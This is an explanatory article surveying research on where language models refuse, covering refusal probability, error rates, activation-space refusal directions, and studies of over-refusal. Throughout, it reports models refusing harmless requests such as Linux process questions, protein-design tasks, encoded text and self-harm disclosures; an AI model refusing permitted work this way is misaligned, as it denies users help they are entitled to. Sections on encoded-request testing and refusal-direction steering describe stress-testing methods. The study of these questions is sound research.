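# Mapping where language models refuse: automated search, internal geometry and real-world failures

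## What is a refusal boundary?

A refusal boundary is the set of requests that a language model is about as likely to refuse as to comply with. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with most requests and refuse some. A model will almost always provide a soup recipe and almost always refuse to provide bomb-making instructions, and the boundary lies between such clear cases. Researchers want to locate it because a boundary in the wrong place leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, or harmful compliance, where it answers a request it should have refused.

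### How a system comes to refuse

After its initial training on vast amounts of text, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers usually teach it to refuse in two later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

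Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The developers first gave a model the written safety policy along with a request, and had it reason about the policy before replying. They then removed the policy and trained the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded the model for refusing or complying correctly. Nobody sets the boundary directly, because it depends on how the model generalises from the examples and scores to requests the developers never saw.

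Refusals may also come from outside the model. Many deployed systems include a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them regardless of what the main model would do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection, and warns that the extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model.

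From outside, the two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models and used the providers' technical metadata to tell which layer had acted. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. The test sets' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 blocked prompts harmless. Two of the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no classifier blocks on requests. Such test prompts are difficult on purpose, unlike most ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic classifier system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Even so, mapping what a model learned requires logging the classifier's blocks separately, as Jordan did.

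### Refusal as a probability

Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so the same request can be answered one time and refused the next. In models that reason before answering, the reasoning also varies from sample to sample. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts for which one sampled chain of thought ends in refusal and another in compliance.

So the quantity to measure is p(x), the probability that the model refuses request x. A definition in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes this precise. Let S be the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and O the model's output. The function r(S, x, O) equals 1 if O is a refusal and 0 if it is not. Averaging r over everything the model might write gives

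p(x) = Σ P(O | S, x) · r(S, x, O), summed over all outputs O,

and the refusal boundary is the set of requests where p(x) is near 0.5. The S in the formula matters, because a different system prompt can give the same request a different p(x). One model can have several boundaries by design, too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

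The direct way to estimate p(x) is to send the request many times and have a judge, meaning a model or a rule, label each response as refusal or compliance. Estimating it from the probabilities of a response's opening words takes less computation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal and takes the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sums over a list of whole opening phrases. But a response's opening can be misleading. When Jordan counted refusals by their opening phrases, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of prompts, against 20.9% when judges read the full replies, because it often starts with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, opening phrases undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against 11.5%.

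In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester sends each of five harmless wordings ten times. All five are about shutting down programs on a Linux computer, where a "parent" is a program that has started others, called its "children".

| Wording | Refusals in ten tries (invented) | Estimated p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How do I close a frozen Linux program? | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2. How do I kill a frozen Linux program? | 1 | 0.1 |
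| 3. How do I kill a Linux parent process and its children? | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4. How do I kill the children first, so the Linux parent can't save them? | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5. How do I slaughter a Linux parent and its children and leave no survivors? | 10 | 1.0 |

The estimated refusal rate crosses 0.5 between wordings 3 and 4, somewhat closer to 3, but ten tries give only a rough estimate. The model refused wording 3 four times in ten, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.69, so wording 3 may be on the boundary. The intervals for the other four wordings exclude 0.5.

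The number of tries also limits which refusal rates a study can find. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) calculated each rate from three responses, one to each of three wordings of a request, so the possible rates were 0, 33, 67 and 100%. Gondil reports that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% and takes this as a sign that models are rarely ambivalent, but that range would have been nearly empty whatever the models did.

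### Four outcomes and two error rates

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the request, so there are four possible outcomes. The abbreviations come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), with B for "benign".

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | correct refusal (HR) | harmful compliance (HC) |
| Harmless request | over-refusal (BR) | correct answer (BC) |

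The harmful-compliance rate is HC/(HR + HC), the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The over-refusal rate is BR/(BR + BC), the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so neither rate means much alone. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports both rates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, based on 11,000 prompts. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones.

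Both rates depend on which prompts the tester picks. In the invented example, the model over-refuses in 24 of 50 tries, or 48%. If the test had included only the first two wordings, the rate would have been 5%, even though the model and its boundary were the same. Both rates also depend on someone's view of what counts as harmful. *Cannot or Should Not?* separates whether a model refused from whether it should have, and notes that the answer to the second question varies with culture, law and personal outlook. Measuring p(x) requires knowing only whether the model refused.

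Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that grew out of work on radar and that psychologists later applied to perception, turns the two rates into a more informative pair. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

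d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first number, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, measures its overall bias against refusing, and lowering c makes the model refuse more of both kinds of request. The Llama figures give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 1.0, so the model separates the two groups fairly well but tends not to refuse. Changing c alone reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a higher d′.

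Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used c and d′ to test what a system prompt changes. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and the shift went the same way in every model. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. These results suggest that telling a model to be careful mostly moves its refusal boundary and does little to improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. There is less evidence for the three most advanced models, which got only 28 to 30 of these requests each because of cost.

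### Three spaces

"Boundary" is a word from geometry, and people who study refusal use it about three different spaces.

The first is the set of prompts. This set is discrete. In the example, a line between the estimates for wordings 3 and 4 reaches 0.5 a fifth of the way along, but no wording exists at that point. We can define the distance between two prompts, for example as the number of words that differ, but a model may still answer one prompt and refuse another close to it. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

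The second space is a grid of scored properties. A researcher rates each prompt on a few scales and places it in the matching cell. Gondil's 300 requests fill a grid of ten topics by five levels of harm. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"), so the boundary on this grid is close to level 4. Prompts in the same cell may have nothing in common except their scores, and a researcher who chose other scales would get a different map of the same model.

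The third is activation space, which lies inside the model. An activation is the list of numbers, typically several thousand, that represents a piece of text at one layer. Each layer in turn takes a running activation, called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, where ordinary geometry applies.

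A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1. To find one connected with refusal, Joad and colleagues average the activations of 32 prompts that call for refusal, average those of 32 harmless prompts, and take the arrow from the second average to the first. The projection of an activation x onto a direction r is a single number, x · r, which tells how far x extends along r. Cosine similarity compares two arrows by angle and ignores their length:

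cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, x = (3, 4) has projection 3 onto r = (1, 0), and since x has length 5, their cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The best-known direction in this field is the refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely.

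Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for the boundary in activation space. They took the final-layer activation at each prompt's last token and projected these activations onto the two dimensions along which they varied most. Harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and prompts of the kind models tend to over-refuse often lay between them. The arrangement differed between languages even when the content was the same. However, the projection discards nearly all the dimensions, and a point's position between the clusters is only weak evidence of its p(x).

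Distances in these spaces need not agree. Replacing "close" with "kill" is one step in the space of prompts, but it can be a large or small step in activation space, depending on what the model has learned about the two words. Distance in activation space need not match differences in behaviour either. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions for different sorts of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech or of questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering with any of them, by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, had almost the same effect of increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

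A toy case shows how that can happen. Suppose refusal depends only on the first of three coordinates. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and both raise the first coordinate by the same amount. They differ only in coordinates that don't affect refusal.

### Answers that are neither yes nor no

Many real responses are neither a refusal nor an answer. A model may explain the general idea and withhold the details, or ask what the user has in mind. Jordan's judges could label a response "complied", "partial", "refused" or "clarify", while Gupta and Tanwisuth sort responses into six types. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a rubric for finding an explicit refusal in a mixed reply, such as "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews". Under that rubric, advising against something does not count as refusing to do it.

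These choices move the boundary. If two of the six non-refusals for wording 3 were partial answers, counting them as refusals would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 and put wording 3 on the other side of the boundary. Gondil's data show a similar effect on how accurately models predict their own refusals. Counting only full refusals, rather than both full and partial ones, changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points. The change was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to give a plain yes or no.

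Since 2025 OpenAI has trained its models to give answers that fall between full compliance and refusal. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training. Unlike refusal training, it assesses the model's output instead of the user's request. In the supervised stage the model learns to answer directly, to answer in general terms without operational detail, or to refuse and offer alternatives. In the reinforcement stage each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. With invented scores, a thorough but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) gets a reward of 0, a curt refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1, and a useful answer without the dangerous part (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6.

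OpenAI trained two models that differed only in this respect and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The two models were about equally safe on malicious requests, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious requests, the safe-completion model's scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. OpenAI's own models did that grading, but outside reviewers who had not seen the company's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons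 and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

A model trained this way still refuses outright when a user states an intention to do harm. It therefore has two boundaries, one between full and limited answers and another between limited answers and refusals. A judge with only two labels will merge them or miss one. Developers have also changed what they measure. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe-completion rate, the share of responses that the safety policy does not disallow. The card also assesses over-refusal, and the tests were run with the system-level safeguards switched off. Flat refusals and careful partial answers both count as successes in the safe-completion rate, so it can't be used to find where p(x) passes 0.5.

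## Which surface features make a model refuse harmless requests?

According to the shortcut hypothesis, safety training partly teaches a model to react to surface features, such as a violent verb or a suspicious format, instead of to what the user wants. For example, "How do I kill a frozen Linux program?" contains a violent verb but asks for routine computer help.

Training could easily have this effect, because the harmful requests that developers pair with refusals also contain harmless phrases and tasks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may come to associate refusal with its harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and making a video.

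To test this, they took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, giving the harmless ones 80% of the weight. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training and 71.4% after. When GPT-4o made the wording of the rewrites less like the original, the rate fell to 45.4%.

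That fall fits the shortcut hypothesis, but the training also made models refuse far more in general. One model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals and ordinary harmless data refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for crime. So part of the rise in refusals probably came from a general tendency to refuse. Commercial safety training is also much more elaborate than the training tested here.

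### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers test whether a feature causes refusals in a finished model by using matched prompts, which differ in that feature and as little else as possible. The effect on one pair is the difference in refusal probability, p(x with the feature) − p(x without it), and averaging over many pairs estimates the feature's typical effect. Comparing prompts that happen to contain a word with prompts that don't gives weaker evidence, because the requests themselves may also differ. Careful researchers also try a control edit, such as swapping an unimportant word, because any edit might change the response, and they check that their edits preserved the meaning.

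The reverse design keeps the suspicious wording and changes what the user wants. XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, has 250 safe prompts with dangerous-looking cues and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that refuses many prompts in both groups is probably reacting to the cues. OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

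Some recent models still refuse many of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 88.6% of them. On about 250 prompts chosen because most of the paper's eight models refused them, Qwen3.5-27B refused 90% of the time and the older Llama-3.2-3B only 13%. Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5 and its classifier showed that frontier systems also refuse harmless requests.

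### Single words

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether words cause refusals. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and deleted each word in turn to find the one that pushed the model's activations most strongly towards refusal. Another model then replaced that word with a synonym that had no violent or criminal associations. Eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters each answered every version ten times. The swap lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Swapping an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

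However, a milder synonym can also make the request itself milder. GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in writing the swaps, judged that only 61% of them kept the request's meaning, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. On the pairs GPT-6 Luna accepted, the swap lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. So single words cause some refusals, but the larger figures partly reflect changes in meaning. No human annotators checked the pairs.

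Adding a word can have a larger effect. The researchers added words to the ends of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B had almost never refused. Ten of the words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised its refusal rate by 37 points more than neutral words did. But in nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it misread what the user wanted rather than ignoring it.

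A word's effect on refusal also depends on the surrounding text. The researchers ranked 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of the words at the end of harmless prompts that the model already refused, but above only 70% at the end of ordinary prompts. In XSTest, "kill" was the top-ranked word in both safe and unsafe prompts, yet the activations separated the two groups almost perfectly, which a filter that looked only for the word could not do. The rankings also varied between models, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

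Differences are larger in real prompts, but their cause is less certain. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. This correlation doesn't show that the words caused the refusals. Students probably used them more for malware analysis than for reading logs, and a model might refuse to analyse malware however the request was worded.

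Data from Campbell and colleagues suggest that refusals don't follow a simple keyword rule. A statistical predictor given only whether a prompt contained security terms or claims of permission scored 0.57 at picking out the refusals, where guessing scores 0.5. A predictor given a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.83. In the one test where they edited prompts, removing claims of permission lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims caused some refusals.

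The evidence for other suspected triggers is also correlational. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, but the two sets of prompts may also differ in other ways. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the models almost always engaged. The posts were disclosures, so a refusal withheld support from someone in distress. The experiment did not vary the posts' wording, so it doesn't show which features the models reacted to.

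### Dangerous subjects in biology

The subject of a request can also trigger a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 prompts about computational protein design, arranged in 47 bundles of three. Each bundle applies the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein, to three different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein with no security concerns. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

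In May 2026, they gave 19 models the same two-sentence system prompt and the same requests, sending each request five times. Three judge models sorted the replies. The strict refusal rate, which counts outright refusals and deflections, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model included for comparison, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
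|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
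| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to safety because it counts mistaken refusals along with justified ones. Youden's J, in the last column, is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets a J of 0. Kimi K2.6 refused most often overall but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall rate but first by J. The d′ statistic from signal detection shows a similar difference between the two models, at about 2.8 for Grok and 0.3 for Kimi.

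Changes in refusal rate between versions can mislead in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 looks more cautious by overall refusal rate, but its J was only about a third of Opus 4.6's.

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculated it with 15 explicitly harmful requests in place of the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92 because it refused nearly all of the harmful requests, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Grok ranked first in both versions, but for most models the ranking depends on which requests one thinks they should refuse.

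Refusal rates also don't show how often models answer only part of a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64% of the dual-use prompts. Eight other models also refused fewer than half of these prompts but partly answered at least a tenth of them.

The matched design shows that changing the target protein changes how often models refuse. Across all the models, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% on benign prompts to 33.6% on borderline and 41.8% on dual-use ones. It is less clear what the models reacted to, because the prompts in the printed sample bundle also differ somewhat in phrasing and in the software they name. The dual-use prompt in that bundle also calls its target a "select agent", the US legal term for a tightly controlled organism or toxin, and a model could respond to that label without assessing the danger. Among the benign prompts, Anthropic's four models refused 10%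 of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This difference may reflect a policy about which tasks are easier to misuse, but the researchers couldn't rule out keywords as the cause.

Some of the refusals probably came from outside the models. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though the 95% interval is wide (6 to 78) because there were so few models. The judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, as one would expect if a filter had produced standard replies. The Anthropic results therefore describe the service a researcher would use, but may be weak evidence about the boundary the model itself learned.

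*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the wording of its prompts so that a model can't do well just by looking for alarming terms. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. The prompts differ in tone, length and directness, and some risky ones don't name any organism.

### Encoded requests

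A model that refuses too much scores especially well on tests that contain only harmful requests. Testers usually study encoded prompts this way, disguising the text of harmful requests and counting how many the model still refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless prompts, but all in plain text, so they don't measure how often a model refuses harmless encoded prompts.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each request in three versions: plain text, encoded text inside a template (a standard message telling the model that the text was encoded), and plain text inside the same template.

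| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmless, template only | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 10% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 11% | 12% | 88% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% | 16% | 46% | 93% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 1% | 12% | 91% | 64% |

All four models refused 88 to 98% of encoded harmful requests. Llama refused harmless requests about as often, while Qwen still refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The usual test, which includes only harmful requests, would make all four models look safe, but it would also give a score of 100% to a program that refused every message.

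The template-only version isolates the effect of format. It raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, even though the text was still readable. Refusals rose less in Tülu and barely at all in Qwen, so a format that causes refusals in one model may have no effect on another.

The result also depends on the encoding. With the first encoding, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, but with a second, its refusal rate was 18 points higher for harmful requests. The researchers object that the usual test can't distinguish a policy of refusing all encoded text from an ability to recognise harm. They take no position on whether that policy is sensible, though one could argue that it is, since few ordinary users send encoded text.

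Without harmless controls, a test can also miss real improvement. The researchers compared three successive stages of Tülu's training. Between the first and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. Only the harmless requests showed that the model had become much better at telling the two apart.

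### Who the user claims to be

Users sometimes mention their age, race or politics in a request, and an experimenter can change that detail while keeping the rest of the request the same. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity. Newer experiments give mixed results.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) changed one word in a user's introduction of himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. The user then asked the model to respond in one sentence to a fragment of Wikipedia text. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate was 7.5 points higher for the Black user than for the White user, and 1.8 points lower for the Singaporean user than for the White user. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

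Since only one word changed, the stated identity caused the difference in Gemma's results. But the researchers counted any failure to complete the task as a refusal. Of 1,743 such failures, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the White user received more of those than any other user. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The three versions with an introduction account for 1,478 of the evasions, so having any introduction also seems to have mattered. The experiment is good evidence that identity can affect whether a user gets a useful reply, but weak evidence about refusal on safety grounds.

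Political questions gave clearer differences. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Llama models' refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 points with the ideology or race in a user's biography, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. The models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested the user was conservative. Topic mattered most for Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 72% of questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine.

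In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), naming the speaker's identity changed how often models refused requests for humour about particular groups, by between −16 and +20 points. Some of the jokes might be offensive no matter who asks, so the refusals weren't necessarily mistakes.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, assigned personas to the model rather than describing the user to it. They tested 16 open models with 15 personas on three text-labelling tasks. Personas had less effect in newer Llama and Qwen models, though Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. The task and the choice of model affected refusals more than the persona did. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another.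 On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama3.2-3B 0.1%.

In two experiments on everyday advice, the user's stated identity had no effect on refusal. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports no refusals from GPT-4 or Llama on 30 career questions, whichever of eight identities the user stated. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found no refusals on mental-health questions, with or without a stated sexual orientation. But these questions were far from anything the models would refuse, so the experiments can't rule out an effect on more sensitive requests.

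## Does the decision hold when a request is repeated or reworded?

A model can decide differently when it gets the same request twice, so a different decision after rewording does not by itself show that the wording mattered. If the model refuses a request with probability p, two tries at that request end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a request exactly on the boundary (p = 0.5) and 9.5% for one that the model refuses 95% of the time. Any study of rewording needs to measure this baseline by repeating requests unchanged.

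### The same request, many times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the token it rates most probable, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. The five tries at one temperature differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows how many requests "flipped", meaning that their five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

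| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flips at temperature 0 are surprising because the model no longer picks tokens at random. Larsen suspects that rounding causes them. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounded totals slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may change too. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Batching, where a server processes several requests together, is one source of such variation. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in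 LLM Serving* (2026) reports that batching flipped 0.51% of results on safety tasks and 0.14% on tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

The judge caused some of Larsen's flips as well. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. Llama gave five identical responses to 643 requests, and the judge's labels varied for one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and the labels varied for 9. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. The true number is probably higher, because this check can't detect judge errors on the other 722 requests, where the responses differed. If the judge's labels varied at the same rate across all 876 requests, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. For Llama, the same extrapolation gives one or two out of about 45. Larsen couldn't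 run the check on the other two models.

Across all 20 tries, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label. Counting partial answers as refusals cut this to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips were small ones, between refusing and partly answering.

Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop can't all be attributed to judge error, since the judges probably disagree most about responses that really are borderline.

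The same judge may give different verdicts when its instructions change. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave one judge three equivalent versions of their rubric, and agreement between its verdicts under the different versions averaged a kappa of 0.75.

Judges agree more on whether a model refused than on whether it complied unsafely, so a map of refusals depends less on the choice of judge than a map of unsafe compliance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) studied requests with translated parts and compared the labels of two judges. Their kappa was about 0.95 for refusal, but for unsafe compliance it was 0.47 on Gemini's responses and 0.21 on DeepSeek's. Swapping one judge for the other raised Gemini's measured unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%.

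The flips in Larsen's data were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label, and sorted requests into subjects by keyword. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. People would also be least sure that answering a copyright request does any harm.

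How many times a tester needs to repeat a request depends on what they want to know. For Llama at temperature 1, a single response matched the majority of five only 90.3% of the time, so a map built from single responses would misclassify about one request in ten. At temperature 0, the match rate was 98.7%.

Averages are much steadier than results on single prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 safety prompts to four models up to 100 times each. As temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the average failure rate barely changed for GPT-4o and two small open models. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% to 3%, but three-quarters of that model's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish rather than harmful answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and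 Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, variation between repeats was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the overall average. The choice of judge contributed the most.

### When rewording changes the request

Rewording a request, unlike repeating it, may slightly change what it asks for. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested harmless questions about local businesses in several wordings. The models never refused the wording that asked for a list, but when the question concerned doctors or nursing homes, they refused the wordings about advice and trust 64 to 84% of the time. Asking whom to trust with one's health is different from asking for a list of names, and a developer might want a model to treat the two questions differently. Still, they look like paraphrases, and the difference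 in refusals would probably surprise a user.

Even careful paraphrasing can unintentionally change a prompt's meaning. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five wordings of an objection to a model's answer, all meant to apply the same pressure. Models appeared to abandon their answer without giving a new one 0.9% of the time after one wording, but 25 to 30% of the time after three others, which had dropped an explicit request to reconsider. One wording told the model that its friends disagreed, and models replied that they had no friends. Relabelling the responses showed that between half and nearly all of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were objections of this sort.

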